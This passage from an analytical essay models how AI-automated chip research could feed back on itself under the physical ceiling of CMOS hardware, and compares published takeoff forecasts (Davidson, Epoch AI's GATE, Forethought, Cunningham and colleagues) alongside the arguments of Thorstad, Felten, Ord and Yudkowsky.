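Faster design shortens only part of the wait for better chips. Jalapeño's first samples arrived in May 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems this year and more capacity in 2027. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design, three to make and another eight to become available in large numbers, or 29 months in total. Halving the design time cuts the total to 20 months, a reduction of about a third. Even if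 design took no time, the other 11 months would still limit the speed of a self-improvement loop.

### Manufacturing

Agents are beginning to work on manufacturing as well. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that Synopsys plans to make generally available by the end of 2026. Their work includes process simulation and mask synthesis. A mask carries the pattern that a lithography machine projects onto the silicon. Light blurs fine details, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed one come out right. Calculating this distortion better can make existing machines print more accurately, but it does not improve the machines themselves.

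Manufacturing matters more for the ceiling than the present uses of AI suggest. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip needs about 15,000 transistor switches for every 16-bit operation, each using about 4.8 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules. The middle values in the 2023 model of the CMOS ceiling correspond to 4,800 switches at about 3.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules each. Better circuits could therefore cut the number of switches to about a third, but the energy per switch would have to fall by a factor of about 130. Designers can reduce that energy somewhat by shortening wires, but most of the reduction depends on lower voltages, smaller transistors and better insulation between wires.

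Those changes need new processes, materials and machines, and engineers have to confirm them on real wafers. Simulation can replace some of those wafers, but it is least reliable for new materials and structures, for which there are few measurements to check it against. One wafer takes three months to make, and in that time a design agent that takes ten minutes per attempt can make about 13,000 attempts.

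## The mathematics of a chip-research loop with a ceiling

When AI systems do the research on the chips they run on, better chips let them do more research, which improves the chips further. Adding this feedback to the equation for research returns gives an estimate of how quickly the loop could use up the remaining room for improvement in CMOS, and how much the ceiling would slow it.

With H for chip quality and S for research effort per year, the equation is

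dH/dt = g × S × H<sup>1−β</sup>

H and S both equal 1 today, so g is today's growth rate. As before, β measures how quickly gains get harder to find, and r = 1/β.

### Constant, growing and self-supplied research

If research effort stays at today's level, H<sup>β</sup> rises by the same amount, βg, every year. Chip quality then grows as a power of time:

H = (1 + βgt)<sup>1/β</sup>

Chips keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If effort instead grows at rate βg, it exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and quality grows exponentially as H = e<sup>gt</sup>.

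In the third case, AI running on a fixed number of chips does all the research. Doubling the quality of those chips doubles the research they can do, so S equals H:

dH/dt = g × H<sup>2−β</sup>, which gives H = [1 − (1 − β)gt]<sup>−1/(1−β)</sup>

If β is below 1, so that r is above 1, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the growth rate keeps rising. If β is 1, growth is exponential, and if β is above 1, the growth rate falls.

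Growth accelerates in this case even though returns diminish. With β at 0.2, each doubling of quality takes 15 per cent more research than the last, but the research is done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 1.15/2, or about 57 per cent, of the time the previous one took.

The table uses β = 0.2, initial growth of 35 per cent a year (compounded continuously) and a 207-fold improvement, the central estimate of what is still possible in CMOS.

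| Research effort | Time for a 207-fold gain | Time per doubling at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 27 years | 5.8 years |
| Growing by 7 per cent a year | 15 years | 2 years |
| Proportional to chip quality | 3.5 years | 10 days |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The values of β and g come from transistor counts, but the 207-fold limit is Ho and colleagues' estimate of how much energy efficiency can still improve. The example therefore treats energy efficiency as if it were chip quality in general. This is most reasonable for a data centre with a fixed power supply, where doubling efficiency doubles the computing it can do.

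The example also assumes that AI begins with as much research effort as the whole chip industry supplies today. If it began with a tenth as much and had no human help, the loop would take 35 years.

The early doublings take up most of the 3.5 years. The first takes 18 months, the second 10.5 months and the third six months, while the seventh takes 20 days. The height of the ceiling therefore hardly affects how soon the loop reaches it. A 50-fold gain would take 3.4 years and a 1,000-fold gain 3.6 years.

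The value of r matters much more. With the same initial growth rate, a 207-fold gain would take 6.2 years if r were 1.7 and 15 years if it were 1. If r were 0.5, chip quality would rise by the same absolute amount each year, so the gain would take nearly 600 years.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even a slow fall in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. On the chip record, the compounded effect is modest. Over the 7.7 doublings in a 207-fold gain, the work per doubling rises by a factor of 2.9, while the research available rises by a factor of 207. Falling productivity stops the acceleration only if it outpaces growth in the supply of research.

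### Adding the ceiling

The equation so far has no limit, so it needs a term that slows growth as chips approach the ceiling. One simple choice is to multiply growth by the share of the doublings that remain:

dH/dt = g × H<sup>2−β</sup> × (1 − ln H / ln 207)

When half the doublings available before the ceiling are used up, chips improve half as fast as they otherwise would. Completing nine tenths of those doublings, a 121-fold gain, takes about 5 years, compared with 3.5 years without the extra term.

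With a ceiling, growth peaks and then falls. It peaks when chips can still improve by a factor of e<sup>1/(1−β)</sup>, or about 3.5, wherever the ceiling is. If chips can improve 207-fold in total, the peak comes after 4.7 years, when they have improved about 60-fold. At the peak, chips double in quality about every four months, compared with every four weeks at the same point without a ceiling.

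Nobody has measured how returns fall near the limit of a hardware paradigm, so the form of the extra term is a guess. In logistic growth, the standard model of a process that levels off, growth depends on the remaining distance to the limit, measured in ordinary units instead of doublings. With a term of this kind, 1 − H/207, growth is almost unchanged until the last few doublings, and the 121-fold gain takes 3.6 years.

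Human population followed a similar course. Its doublings after the year 1100 took 660, 140, 60 and then 40 years, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). A larger population could grow more food and think of better ways to grow it, which let the population grow faster. Thorstad describes a model from 1960 that extended this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The acceleration was real, but nobody could have worked out the population's limit from it. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

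### What the example leaves out

Chip research needs laboratories, test wafers and equipment as well as thinking, but the closed loop assumes that thinking is the only input. Davidson and colleagues assume that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, which cuts r from about 5 to about 3 if the other inputs don't grow. After several further adjustments in both directions, they still think r is comfortably above 1. They put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at very roughly 65 per cent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

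The loop's speed depends on more than r, which at 3 would by itself suggest a loop almost as fast as the original. When thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs and the rest are fixed, research effort rises as H<sup>0.6</sup>, and the 207-fold gain takes 6.3 years.

This calculation still allows extra thinking to make up for missing experiments, for example through better simulations. The loop is slower if researchers need some experiments that take a fixed time. The total time is then a weighted average of 3.5 years for the closed loop and 27 years for the constant-effort case. If a tenth of present research time cannot be shortened, the gain takes 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 27, or about 5.9 years. If four tenths cannot be shortened, it takes about 13 years.

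AI systems also gain nothing from a better design until the chips are made and installed. The next table adds each obstacle separately to the version without a ceiling.

| Change to the closed loop | Time for a 207-fold gain |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years |
| Better chips reach the AI researchers once a year | 5.1 years |
| Better chips reach them every 29 months | 7.1 years |
| AI companies replace a fifth of their chips each year | about 8 years |
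| Thinking is 60 per cent of research inputs, and the rest stay fixed | 6.3 years |
| Four tenths of research time cannot be shortened | 13 years |

The 29-month figure is the total from the earlier example of a new chip. In the two rows with periodic deliveries, every chip is replaced at once, which is optimistic.

Several modest obstacles can together remove most of the acceleration. Suppose thinking is 60 per cent of the inputs, companies replace a fifth of their chips each year, and growth slows as fewer doublings remain. A 121-fold gain then takes 17 to 18 years, with chips improving by roughly 30 per cent a year for most of that time. Human research growing by 7 per cent a year would take about 25 years under the same ceiling. AI would still save several years, but progress would look much like past progress.

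That combined case is pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the number of chips and laboratory equipment constant. AI companies are buying far more chips each year, and a richer industry could build more laboratories. Either would shorten the times in the table, though new laboratories would not speed up a step that takes a fixed time.

### Why runaway growth needs ever shorter cycles

Without a ceiling, the closed-loop equation predicts infinite chip quality after 3.57 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this prediction depends on treating feedback as continuous. In a real loop, each improvement has to go into use before it can help with the next, so quality rises in steps.

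If each step of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount to quality, so quality remains finite at every date, however large the steps become.

For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, two conditions have to hold:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- The gains from successive steps must add up without limit.

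If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the times add up to two years, so infinitely many generations fit into that period. A fixed gain per generation is then enough for runaway growth. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the times also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so runaway growth is impossible however large the gain per generation. The "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes has both a finite total time and a fixed gain per generation, because each doubling of speed halves the time to the next.

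Chip research cannot come close to the required sequence. Making one wafer takes about three months, and Ord cites designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography as a loop that takes decades. Better factories and more simulation could shorten these times, but the physical steps would still take some minimum time.

How much this result matters in practice depends on the size of each step. In the version of the example with yearly deliveries and no ceiling, chip quality would be 70 times today's after five years, about 20,000 times after six, and 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> times after seven. These numbers are finite, as Ord's theorem requires, but growth this fast would still exhaust the improvements possible in CMOS, so ruling out a mathematical infinity gives little protection against a very fast loop.

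The minimum generation time matters more if there is also a limit on how much chips can improve in one cycle. Suppose each cycle can only double quality, because engineers must build and test one improvement before designing the next. A 207-fold gain then needs 7.7 cycles. These would take between 18 and 19 years at 29 months each, about eight years at one year each, and about two years at three months each.

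Ord considers a similar pattern quite plausible for self-improving AI in general. In this pattern, progress starts at the speed of human research and accelerates as automation shortens each cycle. Once cycles cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a faster but steady exponential rate, then levels off near a ceiling. In the chip loop, the steady phase could be short, since CMOS has fewer than eight doublings left by the central estimate.

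### Felten's argument from logarithmic returns

The computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that machines designing better machines would improve at an accelerating rate. In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he uses computer chess as a model. From the 1980s to the 2010s, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent of the points in their games.

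If designing machines is like chess, a machine's output as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Writing I for intelligence, Felten assumes

dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. If chips followed one version of this rule, dH/dt = g × (1 + ln H), with the same initial growth of 35 per cent a year, a 207-fold gain would take about 115 years. Felten accepts that nobody can know whether machine design behaves this way. He finds it plausible because of computational complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect an explosion.

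Thorstad makes a related argument, citing a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. He also points out that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

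Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit used to measure it, as Felten concedes in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a reply to critics. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so when chess programs gained about 50 points a year, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rose by about a third each year. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. Ord considers it unclear whether linear or exponential is the better description.

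Changing the scale used to measure performance does not remove a ceiling on it. Felten cites an estimate that perfect chess play would have a rating of about 3600. The best programs at the time were already rated 3400 to 3500, so if the estimate was right, they had only a few years of improvement left on either scale.

The choice of scale is less arbitrary for a chip loop. A data centre with chips that do twice as much computing can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, even if the copies are no smarter. We can therefore measure the number of researchers in ordinary units of computing, whatever the right scale for intelligence is.

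The chip record also contradicts logarithmic returns from research to transistor counts. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors added per chip each year rose about a millionfold. If that yearly gain had depended only on the logarithm of research effort, it would have increased a few-fold at most. A power law with r of about 5 fits this history far better. Felten himself mentions that computing power grew by 60 per cent a year for decades.

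His argument is stronger against the other half of the loop, the step from better chips to more useful research. People did the research in past decades, so we can't tell from the record how much an extra AI researcher would contribute. But this half of the loop doesn't need to be strong for progress to accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up every way a technology's level affects its own rate of progress. Progress accelerates if, in total, a 1 per cent higher level makes progress more than 1 per cent faster in absolute terms.

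With β at 0.2, a 1 per cent rise in chip quality by itself makes absolute progress 0.8 per cent faster. Feedback through AI research has to add only the remaining 0.2 per cent for progress to keep pace with chip quality. The loop therefore accelerates if each doubling of chip quality increases useful research by more than 15 per cent.

Growth in chip quality can accelerate for a while even if research rises only with the logarithm of quality. Suppose each doubling of quality adds a fixed amount of research equal to the industry's present total. The first doubling then increases research by 100 per cent, the second by 50 and the third by 33. Growth accelerates until chips are about 74 times as good as today's, and a 207-fold gain takes 6.4 years without a ceiling. If each doubling adds only a tenth as much research, growth slows from the start, and the same gain takes 19 years.

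The required increase in research is also higher for logic density, where recent evidence suggests r is only about 1.5, so each doubling of density needs 59 per cent more research than the last. If AI researchers duplicated so much of each other's work that useful research grew only as the square root of their number, doubling their number would raise useful research by only 41 per cent, and a loop based on density would slow down. With the same duplication but an r of 5, the loop would accelerate.

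## What published forecasts assume about hardware

The loop equation gives a time of between three and a half years and several decades for the same improvement in chips, depending on its inputs. Published forecasts of AI progress use very different values for those inputs, and two of them differ on whether chips or software have more room left to improve. Their results also depend on chips to different degrees, so a ceiling on CMOS would change some forecasts a great deal and others hardly at all.

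### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy contains an early formal model of AI takeoff. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with a one-in-ten chance each of less than 0.8 years and more than 12.5 years.

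Davidson guessed that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do a fifth of them. He thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible. Developers can close this gap in three ways, whose effects multiply:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His estimate changed a lot as he added detail to the model.

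| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| More careful treatment of human investment and bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also automates research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The last step shortens the takeoff partly because the inputs are linked. If AI that can do everything is easy to train, the gap cannot be very large. In some runs, AI also automates research more easily than other work.

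Better chips would close little of the 10,000-fold gap in a takeoff this short. At the 25 per cent a year that Davidson's estimates imply, FLOP per dollar would double in three years and rise sixfold in eight. Developers would have to close most of the gap with better algorithms, more money and a larger share of the world's chips. AI also speeds up chip research in the model, but slowly at first. Three years after growth in yearly research spending jumps from 5 to 17 per cent, cumulative research is growing by only about 7 per cent a year.

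The simulations leave out the delay between developing a technology and using it. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for this and for possible sudden jumps in ability. His median stayed at three years, but the range from his 10th to his 90th percentile widened to 0.3 to 20 years. The omission is serious for chips, because the new chip in the earlier example took 29 months to go from the start of design to large-scale use. At that pace, a three-year takeoff would leave time for only one round of the chip technology loop.

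### GATE's hardware equation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that users can run with their own assumptions. It follows money from investment in chips and research to automation, and from automation back to investment. Its equation for chip quality H, measured in operations per year for each dollar spent on hardware, is

growth rate of H = θ × I<sup>λ</sup> × H<sup>−φ</sup> × (log H<sub>max</sub> − log H) / (log H<sub>max</sub> − log H<sub>0</sub>)

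Here I is yearly spending on chip research, λ is the allowance for duplicated work, and φ replaces β. H<sub>0</sub> is today's quality, H<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, and the final fraction is the ceiling term from the loop example.

By default, the model starts with $100 billion of chip research a year and chips that improve by 27.5 per cent a year. Epoch AI based its φ of 0.077 on Davidson's estimate that r is 5.2 for AI chips, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. To get a λ of 0.14, it multiplied 0.4, a value from the Stockfish chess data, by 0.35. It made this adjustment because a 1 per cent increase in research spending buys much less than 1 per cent more research labour.

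In steady growth r is λ/φ, so these defaults imply a return of 0.14/0.077, or about 1.8. That is much lower than Davidson's estimate of 5.2, on which they are based. The reduction is hard to justify, since Davidson had already measured research by spending in making that estimate.

A low λ also means that a surge of research achieves little. With the default ceiling and constant spending, chips would take about 26 years to improve 100-fold. Ten times the research budget would cut that to 19 years, and a hundred times the budget would cut it to 14. With λ at 1, the top of GATE's range, ten times the budget would cut it to less than three years. Once chips had improved 100-fold, keeping up today's 27.5 per cent growth with the default λ would take about 480 times today's research spending, or $48 trillion a year, which is nearly half of world output in 2025.

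On the other hand, the default ceiling is very high. It allows chips to become 100,000 times as good per dollar. Epoch AI derived it from the CMOS energy limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, in three steps:

- A chip at the limit performs about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations per joule.
- At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules, enough for roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
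- Spread over a ten-year life, that is about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year for each dollar.

The starting value of 10<sup>18</sup> comes from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, so part of the 100,000-fold gain is a change of number format. With 16-bit numbers at both ends, the possible gain is about 11,000-fold. That figure still assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, which is not an improvement in chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the possible gain is about 1,100-fold, close to the bottom of the range that GATE lets users choose.

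GATE handles delays in chip production indirectly. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30 per cent a year, and a better design improves only new chips, whereas a better algorithm improves every chip at once. Expanding production quickly is also very expensive, and in the fastest expansions, doubling the rate of growth multiplies the cost by up to 16. To keep waste heat manageable, the model caps all computing on Earth at what chips near the CMOS limit could do with 1 per cent of the planet's sunlight.

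### Forethought's odds for the three loops

Forethought estimates how much room for improvement each of its three feedback loops has. It also estimates the chance that each loop would accelerate by itself, ignoring human obstacles.

| Loop | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | about 65% | 2 within the present paradigm, 6 at the Landauer limit |
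| Chip production | about 80% | 5 on Earth, 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, and a 90 per cent chance that all three loops together would.

The headline totals assume six orders of magnitude of improvement in chips, but four of those need a technology nobody has built. Forethought equates about three orders of magnitude of effective compute with one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The two orders of magnitude left in CMOS are therefore worth about two thirds of such a jump, compared with four jumps from software.

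GATE assumes roughly the reverse, with chips able to improve 100,000-fold and software only 10,000-fold. The chip estimates differ partly because GATE uses price, which can fall further than energy use. The software estimates differ more, by eight orders of magnitude. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10<sup>29</sup> operations of training, while a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. That leaves five orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible. Epoch AI considered a similar comparison with the brain but based GATE's default on past progress. Algorithms had improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI's researchers thought another four more likely than not.

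Neither figure comes from a physical calculation like the one for CMOS, but the choice between them determines whether a forecast treats chips as a major or minor source of future progress.

### From five doublings to 65 per cent

Forethought's 65 per cent estimate for chips is lower than its evidence on returns would suggest. Its adjustment for laboratories and equipment reduces r from about 5 to about 3, still three times the value needed for acceleration. For software, Forethought cites a central r of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If that range covers 80 per cent of the possibilities, the chance that r is above 1 is 58 per cent, close to Forethought's stated 50 per cent. If r for chips is equally uncertain around a central value of 3, the same calculation gives 90 per cent. To get 65 per cent, the central value would have to be only 1.4.

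The extra doubt is reasonable if it reflects the ceiling. Suppose chips can improve 100-fold and growth slows in proportion to the doublings used up, as in GATE. Then the loop accelerates at the start only if r is above about 1.3, because the ceiling slows it from the beginning. With r at 1.4, growth is fastest when chips have improved 3-fold, and with r at 3, when they have improved 22-fold.

Equipment could also hold the loop back more than the adjustment from 5 to 3 implies. That adjustment assumes that thinking can always make up for missing equipment, given enough of it. Economists often use a formula that allows for a limit, and Davidson's 2023 model uses one of this type:

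research = [s × K<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − s) × L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

K is the amount of equipment used in research and L is the amount of thinking, with both set to 1 today. The share of equipment in research costs is s, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays fixed, L<sup>ρ</sup> falls to zero. Research then levels off at s<sup>1/ρ</sup> times its present amount, however many AI researchers are added.

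In the next table, equipment makes up 40 per cent of costs, r for all inputs together is 5, and thinking grows in proportion to chip quality.

| ρ | Most that extra thinking can multiply research by | Chip improvement at which growth peaks | Fastest growth compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 98× | beyond the ceiling | 3.7× (at a 100-fold improvement) |
| −0.65 | 4.1× | 16× | 1.7× |
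| −1 | 2.5× | 6× | 1.4× |

The middle value is GATE's default for how well different kinds of work substitute for each other across the whole economy, so it is only a rough guide to chip research. The loop accelerates at first in all three rows, and a forecaster who gave a high chance of acceleration would be right. But chips in the lower two rows would never improve even twice as fast as they do now, so the chance of acceleration is a poor measure of how much a loop matters.

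Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only as AI and robots build more factories.
- In the bumpy scenario, software races ahead by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the chip loops take over after a pause.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip research and factory building, so progress never visibly slows.

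A fixed hardware paradigm would matter most in the bumpy scenario. After the software gains ended, chip research could supply only two more orders of magnitude before further progress required more factories or a new kind of chip.

### Software gains on fixed hardware

Software can improve without new chips, and several forecasts rely on this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats AI systems that get better and faster at research as a growing workforce. Davidson's report uses the same idea to estimate the time from AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks to AI that greatly surpasses them. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AI that matched professionals would multiply research effort more than tenfold. If progress sped up in proportion, software efficiency would double about every five weeks, so he expects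 the transition to take less than a year.

That calculation assumes that software research gets harder slowly enough. Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether it does. In their model, AI progress accelerates without outside help if

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithms > 1

The forecast puts r, the return to research on algorithms, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points, so the response is 0.065/0.01, or 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

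They then compared this with experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, whereas studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> per point, or about 9 per cent. By this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

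Both numbers are rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point has been rising. The result is also sensitive to the assumed return to research. If r for algorithms were 1.8 instead of 1, 9 per cent a point would be enough.

The calibration covers algorithms and holds the supply of computing fixed. Cunningham and colleagues leave a separate model of hardware research to future work, so their result does not contradict Forethought's 65 per cent for chips. The same feedback looks much stronger when r is 5. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally to ability, as the model assumes, doubling the computing used for training raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. At 9 per cent a point, that raises research effort by 48 per cent, well above the 15 per cent that the chip loop needs for each doubling of chip quality. The threshold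 for algorithms is also 15 per cent, but only by coincidence.

This comparison favours chips because it assumes that AI helps chip engineers as much as it helps Anthropic's staff. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, those figures imply 10 to 22 per cent more research for each doubling of computing power, a range that includes the threshold. The comparison also leaves out delays and the ceiling.

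### Low ceilings and linked sectors

Even if a loop passes the test, it may not keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case they call "low ceilings". If a program already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its speed. Research on that program may bring fast gains for a while, but then the gains end, which makes them a "growth spurt" instead of a lasting acceleration.

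A spurt can also end because AI improves only one part of a process. Suppose training needs two kinds of computation whose costs add up, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. Once that kind costs almost nothing, improving it further barely lowers the total, as in Amdahl's law. AI agents working on a small language model seem to run into a similar limit. In a METR experiment, the agents found cheap ways to speed up the model's training, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Human experts could still make the training 1 per cent faster for about $2,500 of labour.

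Chips in a fixed paradigm clearly have a low ceiling. However high r is now, the chip technology loop alone could produce only a spurt, lasting fewer than eight doublings on the central estimate.

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate growth alone may still do so in combination with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one raises research productivity in others. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth accelerates if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

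The arithmetic is simple with two sectors, software and chips. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in effective compute increases software research by a<sub>S</sub> per cent and chip research by a<sub>C</sub> per cent. If neither sector accelerates alone, the two together do so when

a<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>S</sub> + a<sub>C</sub> × r<sub>C</sub> > 1

The strengths of the loops add together. The estimate of 9 per cent against 15 puts the software term at about 0.56, so chips would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If r for chips is 5, that requires only a 6 per cent rise in chip research for each doubling of effective compute. If r is 1.5, the recent value for logic density, it requires a 22 per cent rise.

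Small amounts of automation outside software can make a large difference in these forecasts. In a simulation that Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors fitted to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

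Growth in the simulation can become infinite only if nothing in it has a binding limit. If the chip sector has a limit, its term shrinks to zero as chips improve, leaving only the software term in the sum. That term is 0.56, so progress would slow down again. The linked loops would keep accelerating only if the software loop, or a loop outside chip research, had become strong enough by then.

### Thorstad and Yudkowsky

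Thorstad cites the rising difficulty of research and the physical limits on computing as reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. For chips, rising difficulty alone is a weak objection, because r has been so high. The two reasons together make a much stronger case. Chip research has high returns, but physical limits leave little room for improvement. Algorithms may have more room to improve, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate their returns at only about 1, which leaves little margin for bottlenecks or duplicated work. A critic can therefore accept that chip progress would accelerate for a few years and still doubt that anything would sustain the acceleration afterwards.

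The critic can add that the two limits may be connected. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that recent advances in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Algorithmic efficiency improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times a year at small scale. An extreme version of this idea is

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, ability can't exceed T<sup>2</sup>, however good the algorithms get. In that world a ceiling on chips would also limit software, unless companies kept building more chips.

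Yudkowsky replies in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the historical record is a poor guide to self-improvement, because the semiconductor industry added researchers whose brains stayed the same. Self-improvement would also make each researcher more intelligent, and he sees no reason to expect the same returns from that as from hiring. He points to human evolution, in which a few-fold increase in brain size took our ancestors from the abilities of apes to science and industry, which no number of chimpanzees would have developed.

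*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a formal model. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done with a given amount of computing on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The paper criticizes a standard model for implying that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible, an estimate based on the number of researchers would overstate what a huge number of mediocre AI researchers could achieve and understate what a smaller number of brilliant ones could.

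Better chips mainly let a company run more AI researchers, although they also let it train more capable ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies less to the feedback from chips than to the feedback from software. More intelligent researchers could also raise r for chip research above 5. But they would still face the same ceiling, so they would reach it sooner and have to look for a new paradigm.

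Thorstad and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about software than about chips. A hardware ceiling removes only a small part of the possible progress if better algorithms can keep raising AI's abilities on a fixed stock of chips. If improving algorithms takes ever more computing, the ceiling limits software progress too. The main question is how much computing software research requires, and the evidence is mixed.

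The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years, which suggests that software can advance by itself. That reduction is more than three times the central estimate of the energy-efficiency gain still possible in CMOS. But researchers made those advances while their supply of computing was growing very fast, and they used a lot of it for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

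Past researchers also had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed amount of computing, because they expected to have more each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips might find such algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, have tried to estimate from past data how far research labour can replace computing for experiments, but the results were inconclusive. AI companies could measure this directly by randomly varying how much labour and computing each research team gets, though the experiment would be expensive.
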